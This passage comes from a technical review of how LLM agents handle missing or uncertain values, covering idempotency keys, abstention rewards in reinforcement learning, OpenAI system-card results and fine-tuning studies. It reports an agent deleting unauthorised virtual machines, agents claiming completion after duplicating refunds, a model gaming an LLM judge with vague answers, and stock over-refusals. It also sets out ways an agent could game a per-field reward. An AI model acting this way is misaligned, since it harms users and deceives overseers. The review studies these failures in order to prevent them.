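In a third kind of fault, the network delivered a request twice, and the same models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of runs. Kovalenko and Redchych cite both figures as cases of agents repeating a write, but in the 74% of runs, the network made the second copy and the agent received an ordinary success message. All these rates come from runs where Li introduced a fault, so they don't show how often agents duplicate actions in normal use.

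Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicates when requests may arrive late. Imagine two situations that begin with the same timeout. In the first, the refund request is lost for good. In the second, it takes effect δ seconds later. Suppose the agent always completes the task in the first situation within T seconds, which it can do only by sending the refund again. If new refunds take λ seconds to show up in the records, and

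δ > T + λ

then every check the agent makes before resending gives the same result in both situations. It therefore sends the refund again in the second situation too, and the customer gets two.

Waiting helps if the service guarantees that no request will take longer than a known time. The agent can wait that long, plus any delay in updating the records, and then check them. Few services offer this guarantee. In one set of Li's tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and even waiting an hour per run prevented fewer duplicates than changing the tools did.

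That change let every tool accept an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. If the assistant sends a refund with a key and later repeats it with the same key, the service detects the repeat and doesn't pay again. This works whether the first request failed, succeeded or is still on its way. When all the tools accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

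*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines keys with checks before each retry. It calls the danger that remains without keys a "small window". Requests this late may be rare, but judging by Li's 56%, an agent is more likely than not to duplicate the action when one arrives.

The paper's software calculates each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time. A guessed argument could therefore change the key between attempts. If the assistant invents "damaged" as the refund reason and then writes "late" when it tries again, the payment system would treat the second request as a new refund. Developers can avoid this by creating the key once, before the first attempt, and storing it with the planned refund.

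Software that retries failed calls automatically needs the same care. In Li's tests, every action happened exactly once in 72% of runs, but automatic retries that the agent couldn't see reduced that share to 50%.

If a tool doesn't accept keys, the agent may have to mark the outcome as unknown. It could write "REFUND STATUS UNKNOWN: request timed out, not yet in the records" and ask someone with access to the payment system to investigate. In Li's simulation, agents could consult a human operator and list uncertain actions in the final report. Yet in 90% of the runs where agents had duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed.

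## Which rewards teach a model to leave a blank?

Software can block a refund call that contains a placeholder, but it can't make the model write one. If guesses were sometimes rewarded in training and blanks never were, the model will probably keep guessing, even with good notation. Researchers have therefore tried changing the reward for blanks. Most studied short factual questions, where the blank is an answer such as "I don't know", so their results apply only by analogy to single fields in an agent's output.

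### Scoring each attempt against the others

Many of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Training on one question works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight.
2. A program or another model gives each answer a reward, r.
3. Software converts each reward into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
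4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep the changes small.

A reward therefore matters only relative to the others in its group. If all eight answers earn the same reward, high or low, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

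*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first appeared September 2025) shows that a binary reward can fail to favor a blank over a wrong guess. The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. If a group has only two answers, "I don't know" and a wrong date, both earn −1, so training treats the honest answer and the invented one alike.

A ternary reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstaining now earns 0 and the wrong date earns −1. These rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so abstaining has an advantage of +1 and the wrong date has an advantage of −1.

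The ternary reward can also discourage abstention. A group's mean reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. Abstaining earns 0, so its advantage is negative when right answers outnumber wrong ones and positive in the opposite case. The model learns to answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is the break-even threshold when an error loses as much as a right answer earns.

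Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of questions, with and without documents to consult. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Training | Right | Blank | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
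| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Both rewards made the model more accurate. The binary reward almost eliminated blanks, while the ternary reward tripled them and more than halved the errors. On a set of hard questions that almost no method got right, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time, and the one trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrong.

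Some CRAG questions are closer to filling in a form because they name the possible answers, as in "Which is larger, A or B?", just as a refund tool might list three permitted reasons. Before training, Llama got 39.8% of these questions wrong. After training with the ternary reward, it got 16.5% wrong and left 14.6% blank.

When the models had to answer from memory, without documents, the ternary reward still cut their errors on CRAG but no longer made them more accurate. Qwen's errors fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its right answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%, because it stopped answering some questions it used to get right.

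### The pull towards answering nothing

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that a ternary reward can teach a model to abstain from everything. They trace this to groups that contain wrong answers and blanks but no right answer.

In a group with six wrong answers scored −1 and two blanks scored 0, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each blank has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. A developer might try to weaken the incentive to leave blanks by scoring them −0.9, almost as low as an error. The mean is then −0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.0433. Each blank is now only 0.075 above the mean, but its advantage is still 0.075 / 0.0433 = 1.73.

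Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. In a group of only blanks and wrong answers, a blank's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to blanks, for any rewards that give a blank more than a wrong answer. A single blank among seven wrong answers has an even larger advantage, 2.65.

That push is useful if the model can't answer the question. Early in training, however, the model may be able to learn the answer if it keeps trying. When Gao and colleagues sampled groups of answers from the untrained models, groups with only errors and blanks were more common than the other groups that affect abstention. Training on them can make the model abstain before it can improve. Once it abstains from every question, all its rewards are equal and it stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". In one setting, with 64 questions per update, Llama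 soon abstained every time.

Their remedy begins with a reward that depends on all eight answers in the group. If at least one is right, the question counts as answerable, so a right answer earns +1 and an error or a blank earns −1. If none is right, a blank earns +1 and an error earns −1.

This reward alone would still favour blanks in groups with no right answer, so Gao and colleagues split training into two stages. In the first, half the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Groups with no right answer then have no effect, and the model can become more accurate without being pushed to abstain. The other half use the new reward, so that the model doesn't stop abstaining altogether. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward.

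They tested the method on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, without giving the models any documents. Llama's results were:

| Training | Right | Blank | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Training with KARL produced more right answers than training with the ternary reward, but also more errors. The difference was larger for Qwen, where right answers rose from 11.9% to 26.3% and errors from 5.1% to 24.2%.

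Which method is better therefore depends on how bad an error is. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, KARL scores 26.0 points per 100 questions on Llama, compared with 23.4 for the ternary reward, but on Qwen it scores 2.1, compared with 6.8. If an error loses three points, the ternary reward scores higher on both models. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL because of its results on Xu and colleagues' earlier reliability score, which gives a model credit for answering more questions.

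Both stages of KARL were necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, Llama stopped writing blanks, and the second stage couldn't restore them because there were no blanks to reward. The training questions also had to be hard enough. After training on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, Llama left only 0.5% of the test questions blank and got 51.0% wrong.

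KARL could also punish an agent for correctly leaving a blank, because it treats a question as answerable if any attempt gets it right, even by luck. Suppose the worker never gave a refund reason and the tool accepts three reasons. If six attempts pick one at random and two leave a blank, there is a 91% chance that at least one guess matches the true reason. KARL would then punish both blanks and reward any guess that matched.

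Small groups cause the opposite error. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right, eight attempts all fail 17% of the time, and four attempts all fail 41% of the time. With groups of four, KARL's Llama model left 56.8% of questions blank, compared with 40.6% with groups of eight. Agent tasks can take many steps, so developers may be tempted to use small groups to save compute.

### How much should a blank earn?

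The reward for a blank makes no difference in a group with no right answer, but it does in a mixed group. In a group of two right answers, four wrong ones and two blanks, a blank's advantage is +0.30 if it earns 0. If it earns −0.9, its advantage is −0.50, and the model learns to write fewer blanks.

Wei and colleagues tried three rewards for abstaining, again with Llama on CRAG:

| Reward for a blank | Right | Blank | Wrong |
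|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They concluded that a reward of 0 for a blank works best, because it gave the highest "truthfulness" score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But this score also counts a blank as 0, so it favours the model trained with the same values. If each blank were worth half a point, the model trained with the +0.5 reward would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. A developer has to decide what a blank is worth for the job before choosing the reward.

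Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried a similar range of rewards on two smaller models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. They used four-option questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. The second column below shows how confident a model should be before answering, given the reward for a blank. The last two columns show the percentages of right, wrong and blank answers.

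| Reward for a blank | Break-even confidence | Granite: right / wrong / blank | Qwen: right / wrong / blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The break-even thresholds explain much of this pattern. At −0.5, even a random choice among four options does as well as a blank, and neither model left any blanks. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right when it had to answer. If it couldn't distinguish the questions it would get right from the ones it would get wrong, it would score best by leaving them all blank once the threshold rose above 47%, and it came close to doing so. Qwen started at 67.5%, just above the highest threshold, and continued to answer most questions.

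Granite still had some ability to choose which questions to answer. With a reward of 0, it was right on about 71% of the few questions it answered. But the test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

The same reward can therefore affect two models very differently. A developer who copies a setting from a published study may get a model that never leaves a blank or one that leaves only blanks.

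On open-ended mathematics, Jha and colleagues' model, Granite, had the same difficulty as the version of KARL that lost its blanks. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no such answers to reward, and the rate fell to zero. Jha and colleagues then added a warm-up before reinforcement learning, training the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". After both stages, the model left 39% of the problems blank. Its errors fell from 54% to 26%, and its right answers fell from 46% to 35%.

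*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the incentive to leave a blank according to the difficulty of each question. It adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of every blank, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. Each blank's advantage therefore falls by 0.67 if five of six attempts are right and rises by 0.67 if only one of six is right.

At first, Pan and colleagues put this adjustment into the reward itself. That raised the group's mean reward on hard questions, so training reinforced the rare right answers less. Accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. When they instead added the adjustment after calculating the advantages, it didn't affect the other answers.

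TIAR doesn't solve the problem that Gao and colleagues found. In their group of six errors and two blanks, p is 0, so TIAR raises the advantage of a blank from 1.73 to 2.73. Its measured benefit is also small. It scored higher than the plain ternary reward on 17 of the 31 question sets in AbstentionBench, on a measure that combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how many of its refusals are justified. Each method had one training run, so chance could easily explain the narrow margin.

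Pan and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues in which the user sets a risk level t between 0 and 1. A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −1, and abstaining scores 2t − 1, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. An agent trained this way could use a low threshold for a date in a draft and a high one for a payment.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

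Developers can also leave the choice of threshold until after training by having the model state its confidence. Damani and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), which presents a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.09 if it states 30% and -0.27 if it states 90%. For any true probability p, the average reward is highest when the model states p, and it then equals p². This rewards the model both for choosing its most probable answer and for stating accurately how probable that answer is.

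An agent could attach such a figure to each value it writes. Software could then replace the value with a placeholder whenever the figure was below the threshold for that field, and the shop could change the threshold without retraining the model.

But the reward never favours a blank over an answer with an honest confidence. A 5% guess labelled as 5% still earns slightly more than zero, so the model learns to fill every field, leaving bad guesses for later steps to discard. If someone copies a value without its confidence, it becomes an ordinary guess, as a labelled assumption does when it loses its label.

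Gao and colleagues make a similar objection to ConfClip, a 2025 method that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident errors. They argue that such methods leave many errors in place because the model has no explicit way to abstain.

### Impossible tasks in GPT-5's training

OpenAI has used rewards for admitting failure in a commercial model that works as an agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks came from areas where earlier models had often misled users:

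- Some coding tasks had an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as a missing network connection.
- In tasks that required tools, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return errors.
- In other tasks, OpenAI removed something important from the user's request, such as the image that a question was about.

The last two resemble the unreadable delivery record and the missing refund reason. OpenAI then tested the model on similar problems, including questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. Later cards include three of these tests. The table shows how often each model misled the user, for example by answering a question about a chart it didn't have.

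| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

The first two columns compare GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model, rather than with a version of GPT-5 that had skipped this training. Many other things changed between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. Still, the rewards probably caused much of the drops on the missing-image and broken-tool tests, because those drops are so large and so closely match what OpenAI trained for.

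The improvement was far smaller on AbstentionBench, which is less like the training. GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

The two figures for GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which separates prompts by how strictly they specify the answer's format. With strict prompts such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 answered without the image 89% of the time, compared with 54% for looser prompts. GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time in both cases. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had prioritized the format instruction over abstaining. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 on the looser prompts.

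This may be the most useful result in the cards for placeholders. An instruction to output only an integer has much the same effect as a required number field in a tool call. A model can learn to admit a gap in conversation and still invent a number when the format requires one. Developers who want a model to mark gaps in tool calls should train it on strict formats, each with a permitted way to mark a gap.

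OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. GPT-5.4 was more precise when it already had enough information, but worse at seeking more when something might be missing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted from simulated ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in coding work at OpenAI, Sol went beyond what the user had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case, a user authorised it to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When it couldn't find them in the place it searched, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

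The model made up those three machine names and used them in a destructive action. OpenAI suspects that such overreach comes partly from the model's greater persistence. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks encourages persistence, so developers may need to reward it for leaving honest blanks in those same tasks, as well as in a separate set of impossible ones.

GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at admitting that a search tool was missing. OpenAI describes alignment changes at every stage of Astra's development, from its pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the rewards contributed.

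### Scoring one field at a time

All these methods give one reward to a whole answer or task. A single label of "right", "abstained" or "wrong" can't describe an agent's draft that contains ten good values, one justified placeholder and one invented value. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their three levels poorly suit longer, open-ended outputs. ParaAgent's training scored an agent's plan as well as its result, but not its blanks.

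None of the studies described here trained a model with a separate reward for each field. The scheme below is based on their results, but nobody has tested it in this form. As in the earlier break-even examples, an error loses three points and returning to a gap loses 0.2.

| What the agent does with the field | Points |
|---|---|
| Enters the right value from the user or a source | 1 |
| Marks a value it can't have yet, then fills it correctly | 0.8 |
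| Marks a value that it has no way of obtaining | 0 |
| Leaves a needless placeholder, or never seeks an obtainable value | −0.5 |
| Enters a wrong or fabricated value | −3 |

A fabricated value loses three points even if it is right. Otherwise, the agent could gain points by guessing common answers. For example, if 80% of refunds in the training tasks were for damaged goods, an agent that always wrote "damaged" would average 0.2 points, more than it would get for leaving the field blank when nobody could fill it.

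Suppose a draft has four fields. The customer's name is in the worker's message, the order number is pending, the worker knows the refund reason, and the delivery date is unobtainable. Four attempts might score as follows:

| Attempt | Name | Order number | Reason | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks three gaps and later fills two | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Does the same but invents the date | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3 | −0.4 |
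| Leaves everything blank and stops | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Invents everything it lacks | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −8 |

The totals rank the four attempts sensibly, but ordinary GRPO would still reinforce the invented date in the second attempt. The totals have a mean of −1.825 and a standard deviation of 3.87, so the attempts' advantages are 1.14, 0.37, 0.08 and −1.60. GRPO applies each advantage to the whole attempt. The second attempt is better than average, so training would make all of it more likely, including the invented date.

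Developers could instead compare each field with the same field in the other attempts. The four dates earn 0, −3, 0 and −3, so both blanks get an advantage of +1 and both invented dates get −1. In the name field, the needless placeholder gets an advantage of −1.73. The training software would need to identify which words belong to which field, which is easy in a structured form and harder in an email. It would also need a way to credit actions outside the fields, such as asking the worker for the reason. A reward for the whole task could cover those.

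The abstention trap can reappear within a single field. If every attempt either misreads the customer's name or leaves it blank, the blanks have a positive advantage even though they lose half a point. The name is easy to read, so the model should learn to read it. The developers who build the tasks know which values are available, and could leave out that comparison until some attempts get the value right.

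### How an agent could game the reward

A model in training can exploit differences between the score and what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues saw this when they used a language model to judge whether each answer was right, wrong or an abstention. The model they were training began to avoid the penalty for errors by writing vague answers, which the judge could count as right if they contained the correct fact and as abstentions if they didn't. Gao and colleagues then searched each answer for phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the answers without such phrases to the judge.

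A model filling in a form could hedge by writing "14 March, or unknown". A fixed marker for blanks prevents this if the scorer rejects any field that contains both the marker and a value. The developer would then need a separate notation and score for labelled assumptions.

An agent could also learn to avoid looking for values. Suppose the scorer counts a value as available only if the agent has already opened the record that contains it. If the agent reads a messy record correctly 70% of the time, opening it and entering what it finds scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points on average. If it never opens the record, its placeholder counts as justified and scores 0, so it learns not to look. The scorer should instead count a value as available if the agent could have found it with a reasonable search. Not looking would then lose 0.5 points, so opening the record would be better, with an average loss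 of only 0.2.

Rewarding the agent for filling gaps can also encourage needless placeholders. If it earned a bonus for every placeholder it later replaced, on top of the point for a right value, it could collect that bonus by marking the customer's name as unknown when the name was available, then filling it in. In the scheme above, a value entered late always earns less than one entered immediately, and a needless placeholder loses points even if the agent later fills it.

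Other loopholes depend on who controls the form and the evidence:

- An agent that may choose its own fields could drop the delivery date or add several easy fields. The developer should fix the list and score a missing field as an error.
- An agent could write "reason: damaged" in its own notes and later cite them as a source. Only the user's messages and the results of tools should count as evidence.
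- An agent could ask the worker, "It arrived damaged, didn't it?" A busy worker might agree, and the guess would then appear to come from a person. The scorer could give no credit for answers to leading questions.
- An agent could ask about everything, since each reply is worth 0.8 points. If the questions waste the worker's time, the developer should deduct more for each one.

Even a reward without loopholes has no effect on a model that never writes a placeholder. If every attempt in a group invents the delivery date, all the dates earn −3 and none has an advantage over the others. Like Granite on mathematics problems, the model first needs examples of the behaviour.

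## What can training examples teach?

Reinforcement learning can't reward a placeholder that the model never writes, so developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes the example responses more likely by reducing the loss. The loss is the average of −log P over the tokens in those responses, where P is the probability the model gives a token based on the text before it.

A model learns whatever its training responses contain, including guesses. *ToolWeave* (2026), which presents a method for generating training dialogues, found that more than half of the dialogues from earlier generators contained tool-call arguments that neither the user nor an earlier call had supplied. A model trained on those dialogues may learn to invent arguments too.

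Accurate responses can also teach guessing. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that training only on correct answers gives a model no examples of admitting ignorance. They first had each model answer its training questions. If it was right, they added "I am sure" to the answer. If it was wrong, they supplied the correct answer and added "I am unsure". They then scored, out of 100, how well the trained model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

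A 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 on factual questions about subjects left out of the training, compared with 64.1 after ordinary training. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary training, so the skill didn't always carry over to new subjects.

These examples resemble labelled assumptions because they keep the answer and express doubt about it. Developers have to rebuild them for every model, since each model has learned different facts. But if a worker never gave a reason for a refund, that reason is missing for every model, so developers can build the example once and reuse it.

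### Removing one value from a complete request

The usual method starts with a task that has a known solution:

1. Take a complete request and the correct tool call.
2. Choose an argument whose value the user supplied.
3. Rewrite the request without that value.
4. Make a question or a placeholder the new target response.
5. Keep the original request and call as a second example.

In the refund example, a pair might look like this:

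| | Complete version | Version with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's message | "Refund the customer's latest order, which arrived damaged, and draft the email." | "Refund the customer's latest order and draft the email." |
| Reason in the draft | `"reason": "damaged"` | `"reason": {"unknown": "refund reason"}` |
| Question to the worker | None | "What is the reason for the refund?" |

Including examples that state the reason prevents the model from learning to mark it as unknown every time. If the reason were missing from every example, the model could bring its loss close to zero that way, without using the worker's message. If half the examples include a reason, a model that ignores the message can do no better than give each response a 50% chance. Its average loss at the token where the two responses diverge is then −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and it can lower that loss only by using the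 difference between the messages.

A third version could put the reason in one of the customer's earlier emails and train the model to search for it. Otherwise, the model may learn to leave a placeholder whenever the worker's message lacks a value, even if it could find the value itself.

None of the studies below used training pairs exactly like this one. Most used a question as the target, and one used references to results that hadn't arrived yet.

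### Teaching a model to ask

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) applied this method to an existing collection of tool-calling questions. They had a language model rewrite each question without one of its required arguments, and kept the original as well. They used only tools with at least two required arguments, so that the shortened question still contained something. They also wrote questions on the same topic that the tool couldn't answer. This produced 6,000 training examples, divided equally among calling a tool, asking for information and declining.

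They compared two ways of using this material. In the first, they added the examples to ordinary fine-tuning. In the second, they finished ordinary fine-tuning and then used preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse response to the same request and makes the better one relatively more likely. These are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Chose the right kind of response | Made the right call when one was possible |
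|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-calling examples | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| With the new examples added | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary examples, then preference training | 70.0% | 62.5% |

Adding the examples made the model too cautious about calling tools. Preference training avoided this in the larger model but only partly in one with 4 billion parameters. The smaller model's score for correct calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7% with the added examples and to 54.0% with preference training. To protect ordinary tool use, half of the preference data paired a correct call with one that had a missing argument, a wrong value or a missing step.

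The test questions came from the same rewriting process as the training questions. A language model rewrote the incomplete questions but not the complete ones, so the trained models may have learned to recognise the rewriter's phrasing as well as the missing value. Developers could reduce this risk by having the same language model paraphrase both the complete and the incomplete questions.

In *ASKTOACT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed values from requests on a larger scale, producing 29,821 for training and 5,440 for testing. In one example, a user wants fried chicken from Uber Eats and a Lyft ride to the same address. The rewritten request asks for "some food" and a ride. Some requests kept all their values.

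The target response resembles a form with marked gaps. Before asking anything, the assistant lists every argument and either gives its value or states that it "lacks a clear value". It then asks about the food and the ride company, one at a time, and writes both calls once it has the answers.

In 30% of the training dialogues, the assistant makes a deliberate mistake and corrects it. For example, it asks where to drop the user off, then points out that the user already gave the address. Training excludes the mistake from the loss, so the model learns to write the correction without learning to make the mistake.

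Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it with simulated users:

| | Missing details recovered, before → after | Argument score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar collection of tools | 55.5% → 63.9% | 57.5 → 73.1 |
| Unfamiliar tools | 64.8% → 69.9% | 61.9 → 69.5 |

The argument score measures how many values in the final calls were right. The gains on unfamiliar tools suggest that the model learned something general about checking a request against a tool's list of arguments. But even after training, it failed to recover more than a third of the missing details on the familiar collection.

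A smaller check used 50 requests and a lighter version of the training. Before training, 12.4% of the model's turns asked for something the user had already stated clearly, which is comparable to leaving a needless placeholder. This fell to 9.1% after training on the plain dialogues and to 6.8% with the corrected mistakes.

All the missing values in this study had to come from the user. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't explored values that depend on earlier tool results, such as the pending order number.

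### Recording where each value comes from

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, built training dialogues in which many arguments do depend on earlier results. Three language models divide the work:

1. The first reads the tools' documentation, plans the possible stages of a dialogue and tags every argument with its source. The source may be the starting data, an earlier tool result, an earlier message or a new value from the user.
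2. The second fills in the values and runs each call immediately. If a call fails, it retries only that call.
3. The third writes the messages to fit the finished calls.

Writing the messages last keeps them consistent with the sources. The user's message has to state any new value in full, but it refers loosely to a value that came up earlier, such as "that file", so the model has to trace it.

The software then makes harder versions of some dialogues. It might replace "report.pdf" with "that file" where the user first mentions the report, so the assistant has to ask which file. The user's next message gives the name, and the assistant makes the original call. The software replays the calls and keeps the new version only if the outcome matches the original. Other versions temporarily remove a tool the assistant needs.

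Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 dialogues, at an estimated cost of 49 cents each to generate. They tested it on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls:

| Training dialogues | All multi-turn tasks | Tasks with a missing argument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 15.5% |
| All features | 30.4% | 24.5% |
| No source tags | 24.0% | 21.5% |
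| No harder versions | 28.8% | 22.5% |

Without the source tags, the model lost most of its overall gain. The tags appear to have mattered slightly more than the harder versions even on tasks with a missing argument, though the difference there is only one point. The fully trained model still failed three-quarters of those tasks. The training dialogues and the test used the same simulated software, with different starting data and requests, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar tools.

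Tian and colleagues did not try generating examples with placeholders, but source tags would make this easy. If an argument's source is a call that hasn't returned, the target can be a reference to that call. If its source is a user message and the developer has removed the value from that message, the target can be a marker for a missing value.

### Teaching a notation

Kovalenko and Redchych trained models to write placeholders in the form of references such as `$1.order_number`. Their study, published in October 2026, uses a simulated office called EffectWorld, with 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and task lists. Each tool is labeled according to whether it only reads data, makes a change that the user can correct later, or does something irreversible. A program, rather than a language model, judges whether the agent succeeded by replaying its calls.

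They generated 2,988 training tasks with known solutions and recorded each solution twice, once with references and once with a single call per turn. They combined these 5,976 examples with about 15,000 public dialogues in which assistants use tools. Training a small set of extra weights for Qwen3-4B on this data took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

The table shows the share of tasks completed by the untrained model, which never used references, and by the version trained on a filtered set of public dialogues:

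| Test | Tasks | Untrained, references allowed | Trained, references allowed | Trained, one call per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar office tasks | 498 | 52.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Harder office tasks, some of new kinds | 775 | 51.7% | 81.5% | 79.7% |
| Online shop with unseen tools | 547 | 74.4% | 82.6% | 85.2% |

The references reduced tool-calling turns by 41%, but they didn't cause the higher success rates, since the trained model did about as well without them. Many of the untrained model's failures had other causes, such as sending emails without asking for confirmation.

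The same examples worked on other small models, though less consistently. After training, Qwen3-1.7B and Falcon3-3B completed 99% of the familiar tasks, and Phi-4-mini completed 69%. In the online shop, Qwen3-1.7B completed only 54%, Falcon3-3B 35% and Phi-4-mini 40%.

The trained models rarely used references on NESTful, a separate benchmark where later calls need the results of earlier ones. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to the training, which had shown references only to identifiers and addresses, whereas NESTful requires references to calculated values.

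### Stock refusals

Kovalenko and Redchych's first version looked just as good on familiar office tasks, completing 99.4% of them. But its score on BFCL's main set of single-turn questions fell from 88.0 before training to 31.4. It made no tool call on 374 of 400 simple requests that each needed one. In 255 of those 374, it told the user it didn't have the tool it had just received.

They traced the problem to about 780 examples in one collection of public dialogues, which contained stock refusals such as "my current capabilities are limited to the tools listed". The small model had learned to reply this way to almost any request for a calculation.

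Kovalenko and Redchych removed 1,751 dialogues with stock refusals and limited the number of other public examples that began without a tool call. After retraining, the score recovered to 84.8. However, the filter also removed examples of justified refusals. When no available tool suited the request, the retrained model correctly declined 75.0% of the time, compared with 88.8% before any training.

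A stock placeholder could cause a similar problem. If thousands of examples contain "UNKNOWN: not provided", a small model may start writing it even in fields whose values the user provided. Adding versions of the same tasks in which the user provides every value should reduce that risk.

### Whether bad examples help

Developers can also show a model what not to do. Kovalenko and Redchych made 7,580 pairs of good and bad next steps, covering 18 types of mistake. In one type, the bad step acts on a guessed value, while the good step asks for the value. They continued training the filtered model on these pairs with three methods. As a control, they gave the filtered model the same amount of further training on good examples alone.

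The bad examples made the model worse. On the harder office tasks, the control completed 81.3% and the three other versions between 77.4% and 78.7%. In the online shop, the control completed 83.7% and the others between 62.9% and 71.3%. Some of the discouraged actions closely resembled correct ones elsewhere. For example, one type of pair discouraged handling items one at a time when a single call could handle them all. With one of the methods, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

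A narrower set of pairs, which only contrasted stock refusals with tool calls, raised success in the shop by 4.0 points. But the model then called tools almost indiscriminately and correctly declined only 36.2% of the requests that no tool suited.

Ross and colleagues got better results from preference training, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bad responses. Their model first saw examples from the new collection during that training, so it learned from the good and bad responses together. It also received more data, with a larger share of tool calls. Kovalenko and Redchych's model had already learned from the good examples, and their control separates the effect of the bad examples from that of the good ones. Their study is therefore better evidence on whether bad examples add anything, at least for the types of mistake they chose.

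### Gaps that the examples didn't show

Some of the harder office tasks mentioned a first name that two contacts shared. The agent had to ask which one the user meant before changing anything, and a lucky guess counted as a failure. Every version of the model scored zero on these tasks, before and after training. The first trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting-scheduling tasks. In one run, it used a reference to pick the first matching contact, so the notation made a guess look like a real value from a real source.

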